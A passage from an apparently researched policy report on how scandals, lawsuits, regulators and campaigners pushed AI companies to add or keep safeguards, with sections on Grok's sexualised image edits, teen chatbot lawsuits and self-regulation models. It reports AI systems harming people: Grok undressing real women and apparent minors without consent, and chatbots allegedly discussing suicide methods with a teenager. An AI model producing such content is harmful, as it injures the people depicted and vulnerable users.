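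The arrangements also give assessors more time than they usually get. OpenAI agreed to let SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, test GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release, but SecureBio got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the right-to-warn letter, told KNKX that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change that.

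There is no general answer yet to who pays. Anthropic has discussed trials in which non-profits would use their own funds. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models and admits this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close friends or partners at the companies. The shared audit fund that the Brennan Center proposed for election promises would remove the payment problem, but not the personal ties in such a small field.

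Even an evaluator with full access and secure funding can't order a company to fix anything. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that evaluations also need common standards, a way to report failures to outsiders and a duty to fix those failures. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they won't show whether an app built on its API has a working content filter.

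### A standards body run by the companies

A common standards body could supply some of what Bogen wants. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, the AI industry would fund the new body, independent experts would run it, and it would test advanced models before release.

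The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator but let it stall after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a summary of reporting by The Information. The three companies provisionally named their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The companies hadn't decided whether it would also test models.

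FINRA is a misleading model for a purely voluntary body, because US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. The new body would have no such power over a company that stayed outside, and Meta and many open-weight developers weren't expected to be among the first it assessed. Some people in the industry worry instead that three leading companies would write rules their smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Both concerns could prove justified, depending on how many customers and governments insist on the body's approval.

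The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they don't appear to have launched it.

### What users have won

In their clearest victory, users got OpenAI to restore a model rather than add a safeguard. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the older model that had run FoloToy's bear, from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and complained, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT about six months later, in February 2026.

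That month, some users began boycotting ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI soon tightened the contract, but it is unclear how much the boycott contributed, because the press was also criticising the deal and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had just signed a letter on military uses of AI, as Engadget reported. The surge in Claude's use doesn't show how large the boycott was, because people can start using Claude without leaving ChatGPT.

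Outsiders would struggle to detect even a large boycott. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and 5%, or 2.5 million, cancel in an ordinary month. A boycott that persuades another 500,000 to leave costs the company $10 million a month. The company can see the jump in cancellations and ask people why they left, but if new subscribers replace them, the public sees only a steady total. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing its daily cancellations for that period, but it has little reason to.

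### Do companies grant what is cheap, specific and easy to check?

The staff and researcher campaigns only partly fit the idea that companies give way most readily when a demand requires little of them and outsiders can easily tell whether they have met it.

| Demand | Cheap for the company? | Specific and easy to check? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop tying earned shares to silence | Yes | Yes | OpenAI dropped the clauses in May 2024 |
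| Publish whistleblowing policies | Yes | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic have; Google DeepMind and Meta had only partly done so by June |
| Protect good-faith outside testers | Yes | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic still restrict testing |
| Give evaluators employee-level access | No | Partly | Anthropic has admitted METR; OpenAI offers less |
| Develop ways to slow the frontier | Cheap to endorse, costly to carry out | No | Both companies endorsed it; no system is operating |

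The first two rows support the hypothesis, and the last is consistent with it, since the companies granted only the part that required little of them. The safe harbor is a counterexample, because it would require a few sentences in a usage policy, which anyone could check by reading them. METR's access to Anthropic is a counterexample in the other direction, because Anthropic granted it even though it takes up employees' time, exposes secrets and may produce an embarrassing report.

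Calling a safe harbor "expensive" because it could embarrass a company doesn't save the hypothesis, since METR's access could embarrass Anthropic in the same way and Anthropic granted it. If "expensive" just means whatever companies refuse, the hypothesis predicts nothing.

Whether the company keeps control seems to explain these two cases better. Anthropic chose METR, knows who its six people are and agreed in advance what they can't publish. A general safe harbor would protect anyone who tested in good faith, including people the company had never heard of. Anthropic already exempts vetted researchers from its weapons filter, which fits this explanation. OpenAI gave up control when it released its former staff from their agreements, but by then the agreements were probably hurting its reputation more than the staff's criticism would have. These conclusions are tentative because there are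 so few cases.

If control is the obstacle, campaigners might have more success asking companies to accept testers vetted by a university or an association of evaluators. Companies would know who was testing their models but wouldn't choose the testers.

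## When scandals, lawsuits and regulators forced a change

Companies took months to act on most of the open letters and staff campaigns, if they acted at all, but they have responded faster to scandals. In January 2026, Elon Musk's xAI restricted its chatbot Grok twice in a week after users had it digitally undress women and children in photographs. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and the company said the same day that it would add parental controls to ChatGPT. Journalists, campaigners, regulators and lawyers were often pressing these companies in the same week, so the order of events is the best evidence of which pressure worked.

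### How Grok came to undress people

Grok has its own account on X, the social network that xAI owned. A user could reply to anyone's photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change, and the account would publicly post the altered picture. X gave all its users these image tools in December 2025, according to a Virginia state lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

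*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 pictures that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of all the pictures showed people who looked 18 or younger. When people tagged Grok in a reply, they were nearly always replying to someone else's post. Some teenagers had posted pictures of themselves and asked for something innocent, such as a ballerina costume. Other users then asked Grok to put the teenagers in a bikini or a sexual pose, and it did.

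xAI's usage policy already banned sexualising children and depicting real people pornographically. But in these cases nothing stopped the model from doing what the policy prohibited.

Use of Grok to make images rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

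| January 2026 | Pressure | Response from X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | Press reports; AI Forensics publishes its findings; the UK regulator Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain itself | Grok's account admits "lapses in safeguards" |
| 8–9 | The EU orders X to keep its documents about Grok; Ofcom's deadline arrives | Only paying subscribers can use Grok's image tools on X |
| 10–11 | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia does | No new restriction announced |
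| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | No new restriction announced |
| 14 | California opens an investigation | Later that day, X announces blocks for all users |

The paywall satisfied almost nobody. A spokesperson for the UK prime minister, quoted by Fortune (2026), said it simply turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Tech Brew (2026) reported that people found simple ways around the paywall within hours.

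*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the two measures in the 14 January announcement. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such pictures are illegal.

### Counting the images

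The most widely quoted estimate, 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced and, with the help of an AI tool, classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the scaled-up total as 3,002,712. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated more than 23,000 overall.

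The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The 3 million figure has very little sampling error, but it depends heavily on the definition of "sexualized". CCDH included realistic pictures of anyone in swimwear or underwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, or tell whether a real person had agreed.

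The New York Times used a narrower definition. Its journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Neither estimate is a count of victims, since one person could appear in many pictures.

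### What the blocks stopped

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

Much of that fall probably came before X announced its blocks on the 14th. The paywall would explain a drop in the number of images, but it wouldn't obviously change the share that showed people in bikinis, unless paying users made different requests. It seems more likely that xAI had started blocking requests before it said so. Kapoor also reports that the European Commission had noted "additional measures" at X before the company published its statement.

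The announcement covered only Grok's account and the version of Grok inside X. On the separate Grok app and website, AI Forensics could get much more explicit images, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, it was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. Conger and colleagues found that even on X, where Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, it would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

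Reuters ran the most careful test of whether Grok would sexualise photographs of people who had not consented. Nine journalists in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not agreed or had been abused as a child. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January. Reuters couldn't tell whether the model had changed between the two rounds, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if it hadn't.

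ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, but WIRED had reported in December 2025 that simple prompts could get ChatGPT and Gemini to alter images of clothed women to show them in bikinis.

Blocking new images also doesn't remove old ones. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, and even after X removed a post, the image remained available at its direct web address, according to Engadget. That June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

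### Why xAI acted when it did

Press coverage alone doesn't seem to have forced a change. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported a deluge of complaints by 3 January, along with a post from Grok's account promising urgent fixes. But the chatbot's post was weak evidence of what xAI had decided, and the images continued to appear for most of another week. xAI answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". It also had a commercial reason to wait. On 6 January, X's head of product said that traffic had just reached the highest level in the company's history, though he did not mention the images.

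The restrictions followed official threats more closely. The paywall arrived at about the same time as Ofcom's deadline and the EU order. The wider block came after two countries had cut off Grok and Ofcom had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). California's investigation probably came too late to cause the block, because the share of revealing images had already fallen so far, but it may have hurried the announcement.

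The best evidence that the law mattered is that the second measure applied only in certain countries. In the UK, X said it was complying with a law against creating non-consensual deepfakes, according to TechSpot. Ministers had promised two days earlier to bring that law into force. A company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to limit the measure by country, because a picture made in one country can embarrass it everywhere. But the ban on editing photographs of real people applied worldwide, so national laws don't explain the whole response.

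The influence of the press and researchers cannot be fully separated from that of regulators, because Ofcom acted on reports of the abuse and AI Forensics passed some of the images it found to French regulators. Victims' lawsuits are easier to rule out as a cause of the January blocks. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who said Grok had produced sexualised images of her, sued xAI on 15 January, a day after the announcement.

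### Eleven months of investigations

By early December 2026, the main investigations had led to some further changes but no final ruling against the company, which had become part of SpaceX and changed its name.

- **United Kingdom.** In October, Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. If it provisionally finds a breach, X can respond before the final decision.
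- **European Union.** The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, was still waiting for the outcome on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk".
- **France.** Police searched X's Paris office in February as part of an investigation that also covers Holocaust denial and far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May, the prosecutor put investigating judges in charge, as Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports.
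- **United States.** Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California ordered it on 16 January to stop generating non-consensual explicit images. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia claims that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users to a "lagging product". The company told Rankin that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. No court has yet decided who is right.

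The British investigation shows that a regulator can get changes without a verdict, and even beyond its formal powers. A gap in the law prevented Ofcom from investigating how the standalone Grok service made illegal images. The company still restricted pictures of real people in revealing clothing on that service "following engagement with Ofcom". It later stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tools. Ofcom has reason to claim credit, but its account is believable because the later restriction applied only to UK addresses. The restrictions on revealing pictures may not have fully worked at first, or may have started late in January, since some of the Reuters journalists who got sexualised images that month were in Britain.

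### Teenagers and chatbots

Character.AI lets users hold long conversations with invented characters, and many of its early users were teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself that February at age 14. She claims a chatbot drew him into an emotional and sexual relationship and failed to respond properly when he talked about suicide. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times and he broke its terms by getting around its safeguards.

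| Date | Pressure | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces stricter models for minors and reminders that characters aren't real |
| 9–12 December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI; Texas's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| 25–26 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies; the Raines sue | OpenAI says it will add parental controls |
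| 5–16 September 2025 | California's and Delaware's attorneys general write to OpenAI; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies; parents testify in the Senate | Hours before the hearing, OpenAI announces a plan to predict users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | The lawsuits and inquiries continue | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 28–29 October 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
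| 20 January 2026 | The lawsuits and inquiries continue | OpenAI starts rolling out age prediction |

Several of these responses came on the same day as the pressure. Character.AI must have started work on its new model for teenagers before Garcia filed her lawsuit, because a company can't design one in a day. It may have known that the lawsuit or the press coverage was coming, or it may have planned the changes anyway, so the lawsuit explains the date of the announcement better than it explains the work itself.

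The evidence that pressure caused the change is stronger for OpenAI. In its post of 26 August, the company said it had planned to share more after its next major update but was doing so early because of recent "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in a crisis. It then launched the parental controls within the month it had promised. The timing of the age prediction announcement also suggests that OpenAI wanted something to show the senators, though the system took another four months.

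Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat was the most costly change, because it took the main product away from a whole group of users. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. It didn't mention the lawsuits, but in May 2025 a judge had refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case, and a company facing a possible trial has good reason not to link a safety measure to the claims against it. The Senate bill came only a day before the announcement, so it probably didn't prompt the decision unless the company knew about it in advance. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court would decide whether her claims were true.

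### Protections that depend on knowing who is a child

OpenAI's parental controls take effect only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, so they are not a default safeguard and don't cover teenagers whose parents don't know about them. Linking the accounts automatically turns on stricter content limits. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and may get an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress.

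OpenAI's age prediction runs by default and estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day the person uses it. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage limits, which an adult can remove by proving their age.

OpenAI gave no error rates when it announced the launch, but it matters both how many minors the system misses and how many adults it mistakes for minors. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users who are minors and 9 million who are adults. A system that recognises 85% of the minors gives 850,000 of them the teenage version and misses 150,000. If it also mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, 450,000 adults get the teenage version, about a third of everyone in it. The company can catch more minors by lowering the threshold, but then more adults have to hand over a selfie or an identity document.

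Independent tests of these protections were discouraging. In October 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around OpenAI's parental controls within minutes by logging out and creating another account. Age prediction should make that workaround harder because the new account would also get an age estimate, though the system would have little information to base it on.

Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI nine months after it announced its model for teenagers. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters and recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. The groups chose the characters and defined what counted as harmful, so the rate can't be taken as what an average teenager saw. But the tests show that the separate model still let through a lot of what it was supposed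 to stop. Eight weeks later, Character.AI gave up on making open-ended chat safe for minors and announced the ban.

None of OpenAI's new controls automatically covers a child who uses its models through another company's app. CCDH sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to OpenAI's API and reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53% of them, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the test missed recent improvements and that ChatGPT has safeguards the API lacks. That is a fair defence of ChatGPT, but it also means fewer built-in safeguards for users of homework apps or talking toys that run on the API, where OpenAI leaves most protection of minors to the deployer.

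### What the companies had already promised

Both scandals came after the industry had made pledges on the same subjects. In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that promotes responsible technology, announced principles for preventing the use of generative AI in child sexual abuse. Ten companies signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, test whether their models could produce it, release models only after checking them for child safety, and report on their progress.

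That September, the White House announced voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which includes sexual deepfakes of adults. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models to guard against producing such images and, "when appropriate", to remove nude images from training data. Common Crawl, which collects web pages that many developers train on, signed only a pledge to source data responsibly. xAI signed neither pledge.

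The progress reports that Thorn has published, including those from Civitai and Metaphysic, are mostly the companies' own accounts of their policies and tools, which is also the weakness of the disclosures behind the White House scores. The commitments on intimate images had no reporting schedule, so there is even less to check.

xAI's missing signature probably doesn't explain Grok's failure in the Reuters test. The three rival chatbots that refused came from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of which had signed the Thorn principles. But those principles protect children, and the people in the Reuters photographs were adults. Only OpenAI had signed the White House promise about what models produce, yet Google's and Meta's models refused too. These companies probably had other reasons to block such requests, such as advertisers, large legal departments and years of criticism over abuse on their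 platforms.

The pledges also had little to do with the harm the parents described in court. The Thorn principles deal with sexual abuse, not suicide or emotional dependence, so OpenAI could have kept every promise and still faced the Raines' lawsuit.

Civitai, a website where people share image models, did sign the Thorn principles, but it continued to host models made to imitate real adults, which the principles didn't forbid. It didn't ban content depicting real people until May 2025, when it was under pressure from payment companies and facing new laws on deepfakes. A payment company can insist on almost immediate change because a website that can't take payments may soon have to close.

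### Which pressure did the work?

Meta is the best example of press pressure working alone. In August 2025, Reuters obtained an internal document that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters hadn't yet published its story, so the letter from the 44 attorneys general, which cited that story, can't have been the cause. But Meta gave up very little by deleting a few indefensible sentences, and the deletion didn't prove that its chatbots behaved differently.

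Official questions don't always work either. The FTC questioned xAI and six other companies about children and chatbots in September 2025, a month after the attorneys general had written to xAI. Neither step prevented the events of December. An inquiry gives a company a reason to review its products, but puts little pressure on it until a penalty looks likely. Character.AI, by contrast, was already defending several lawsuits when it banned minors from open-ended chat.

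Civil society's effect is the hardest to isolate, because campaigners and researchers mostly worked through other people. Parents who had sued also testified to senators, and journalists and regulators used researchers' counts of Grok's images. Campaigners did act largely alone once, in January 2026, when 28 groups, mostly women's organisations, published an open letter asking Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. Both companies' rules ban apps that undress people, and they had removed similar apps from smaller developers. Engadget reported later that month that Grok and X were still available and that neither company had replied to its questions.

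In December, the European Commission sent its own questions to both app stores as an EU ban on AI tools that make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent took effect. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* notes that such a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but it can lead to a formal investigation and fines. For Apple and Google, ignoring the Commission carries a legal risk that ignoring the women's groups did not.

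## Why promises erode, and what legal duties add

Legal risk is only one factor a company weighs when deciding whether to keep a safeguard. A simple model shows how different kinds of pressure affect that decision.

### When is a safeguard worth keeping?

Suppose a company keeps a safeguard only when

p × L > c + s

Here p is the chance that someone notices if the company drops the safeguard, and L is what the company would then lose through lawsuits, fines and departing customers. The safeguard costs c to run, and s is the value of the sales lost to rivals that don't have it. The numbers below are invented, because outsiders rarely know the real ones.

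Let L be $30 million, c $2 million and s $8 million. Keeping the safeguard costs $10 million in total, so p must exceed one third. If the company's managers put the chance of being noticed at 20%, they expect to lose only $6 million by dropping the safeguard, and they drop it. Each kind of pressure changes a different term:

| Pressure | What it changes | Company keeps the safeguard if p is above |
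|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; p is 20% | 33% |
| A scorecard that tests the safeguard every year | p rises to 50% | 33%, which p now exceeds |
| Liability that doubles the loss | L rises to $60 million | 17% |
| A rule that makes every rival adopt the safeguard | s falls to zero | 7% |

The rule for all firms lowers the threshold most in this example because lost sales are the biggest cost. If the safeguard cost $8 million to run and lost sales were only $2 million, the rule would lower the threshold only to 27%, and liability would lower it more.

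The model may also explain why publicity protects some promises better than others. If a pause would cost a company $500 million in sales and breaking its pledge would still cost $30 million, the company will break the pledge even when it is certain that people will notice. That would fit Anthropic's choice to weaken its pause pledge in public while keeping its weapons filter, which probably costs far less. Google's decision to turn off its default filters was easier to miss, so closer monitoring might have made more difference there.

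Some of the damage from a dropped safeguard falls on other companies. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost when firms fail to regulate themselves. If a scandal would cost ten similar developers $30 million each, the total loss is $300 million, but a selfish developer counts only its own $30 million. If it counted all $300 million, it would keep the safeguard whenever p was above about 3%.

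The model leaves out people who believe in a safeguard and would keep it even at a loss. It also leaves out recruitment, which may have been a factor when Google gave in to staff objections to military work in 2018. Employees usually know when their company drops a safeguard, even if the public doesn't. If resignations and failed recruitment would cost the company $4 million, the threshold in the first example falls from 33% to 20%.

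Finally, the model assumes that companies know what their safeguards are doing. Some failures are accidents, as when a firm loses a filter while upgrading to a newer AI model. The threat of a fine gives firms a reason to look for such mistakes, but an outside auditor may find them sooner.

### A pledge without penalties

If the model is roughly right, a voluntary programme with no outside checks and no penalties should change little. The chemical industry ran a programme like that for years, and researchers had unusually good data for judging it.

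In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's reputation suffered, and the share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

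AI safety frameworks have a similar design, since each developer chooses its own thresholds and usually decides for itself whether it has met them.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the Responsible Care programme reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. US law required factories to disclose their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox didn't have to rely on the programme's own reports. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

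Members didn't improve faster than non-members, and by some measures they improved more slowly. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, adjusted for size and other differences, while the rate for members rose by only about two points. Companies that polluted more than others of their kind were also more likely to be members.

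The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported large reductions since signing even if the programme had contributed nothing. AI companies' progress reports have the same problem.

King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen". If every company follows the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell the good ones from the bad. A company can also point to its membership after an accident as evidence that it wasn't negligent.

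The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox used a stricter method to control for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Their models also explained little of the variation in how fast companies improved. Members may have looked worse at first because they reported their emissions more accurately.

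They contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's self-regulation body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which one detailed study credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. INPO oversaw fewer companies, they competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. INPO twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. In the terms of the model, p and L were both high and s was low. AI developers compete much harder, and their proposed standards body would not have this kind of regulator backing it.

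### Do outside checks fix it?

Responsible Care later became stricter. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry first resisted his findings, then introduced third-party verification and a system for disciplining members. Members had become more likely to use management systems that reduced toxic waste, which he saw as a sign that the changes were working.

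Two later studies of outside certification, which became compulsory for members in 2005, were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit, but a large one should have been easier to detect.

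ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, seems to have done better. It sets no pollution limits, but certified facilities must pass outside audits every year. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Regulation*, studied 3,709 US facilities, 151 of which had joined by December 2001. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when each facility was breaking air pollution rules.

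Well-run facilities might be more likely to join, which would make the standard look more effective than it was. So the researchers estimated how likely each facility was to join, from data such as its size, past violations and number of inspections, and adjusted the comparison accordingly. They found that joining reduced the time a facility spent breaking the rules by about 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

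That estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. On average, certified facilities were breaking the rules 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. Potoski and Prakash also couldn't tell which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, so some of the effect attributed to ISO 14001 may have come from those programmes.

Regulators and managers repeatedly told the researchers that outside audits discouraged members from shirking. But audits alone can't explain why ISO 14001 did better than the certified version of Responsible Care. One possible explanation is that the ISO study measured whether facilities obeyed existing laws, while the later chemical studies measured emissions and accidents. An auditor checking a specific legal requirement has an easier job than one trying to get a company to do more than the law requires. Potoski and Prakash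 don't claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if the laws were weaker.

If that explanation is right, third-party evaluators will achieve more when they can check AI companies against a law or a precise promise than against a vague phrase such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize."

### Companies that pressure doesn't reach

Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments or answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. A bad grade from the institute probably does them little harm, because a Chinese business choosing a model has little reason to consult an American campaign group. Signing doesn't guarantee cooperation, since xAI and Mistral both signed and also ignored the survey.

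The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. The Chinese government may therefore have influenced these companies more than any foreign pledge or scorecard. The institute's reviewers still wanted more from the companies, and called leaving safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

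Companies that make no promises also make it harder for others to keep theirs. If a developer adds a strict filter and some of its customers move to a rival without one, the developer loses sales and those customers' users lose the protection. The filter may still be worthwhile, but counting only the requests it blocks would overstate how much harm it prevents.

### What a closed filter can do when open models exist

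Open-weight models create a different problem, because users can remove the safeguards even if the developer wants to keep them. The developer can do more before release, for example by leaving the most dangerous material out of the training data, since putting missing knowledge back is usually harder than removing a refusal.

A closed provider's safeguard can therefore keep a dangerous ability out of general reach only until an open-weight model gains it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of scientists published in February 2026, put the gap at less than a year.

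These estimates are only a rough guide to any particular danger. They rest largely on general benchmarks, and an open-weight model can catch up in mathematics while remaining well behind in biology or hacking. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so some people who could legally download them can't run them. But someone could steal a closed model's weights, which would end the delay at once.

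A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some of its runs cost less than $50. If Anthropic limits access while software companies fix those flaws, an open-weight model with the same ability will do less damage six months later. The delay is worth much less if nobody uses it to prepare. It also helps less against biological weapons, because no one can distribute immunity the way companies distribute software updates.

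Open-weight models matter less for more ordinary harms. A pupil using a homework app isn't going to download a model and retrain it. The app's maker chose the model, and if it chose a closed one, the provider's default filter still protects the pupil. Filters may be pointless against a determined attacker, who can get an open-weight model instead, but that is a poor reason to turn them off for everyone else.

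An app maker that chooses an open-weight model may still rent it from a cloud company instead of running it on its own computers. Campaigners can therefore press the large hosts of these models to turn on filters by default, even where the model's developer has lost control of it.

### How one promise became a legal duty

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, to be open about how they carried out their commitments. The EU, California and New York have since turned parts of that promise into legal duties, and Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315.

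The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign the code but must still meet the Act's requirements.

California's SB 53 is more direct. It requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. They must also update the framework every year and send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach.

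| Text | Duty | Verification | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish a framework | No set checker | None | February 2025 deadline |
| EU code of practice, with the AI Act | Write and follow a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where needed to manage the risks | The AI Office can demand information and test models; the code usually calls for outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
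| California's SB 53 | Write, follow and publish a framework, and update it yearly | Reports to the state and protection for whistleblowers; no compulsory outside audit | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Write, follow and publish a framework | A new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

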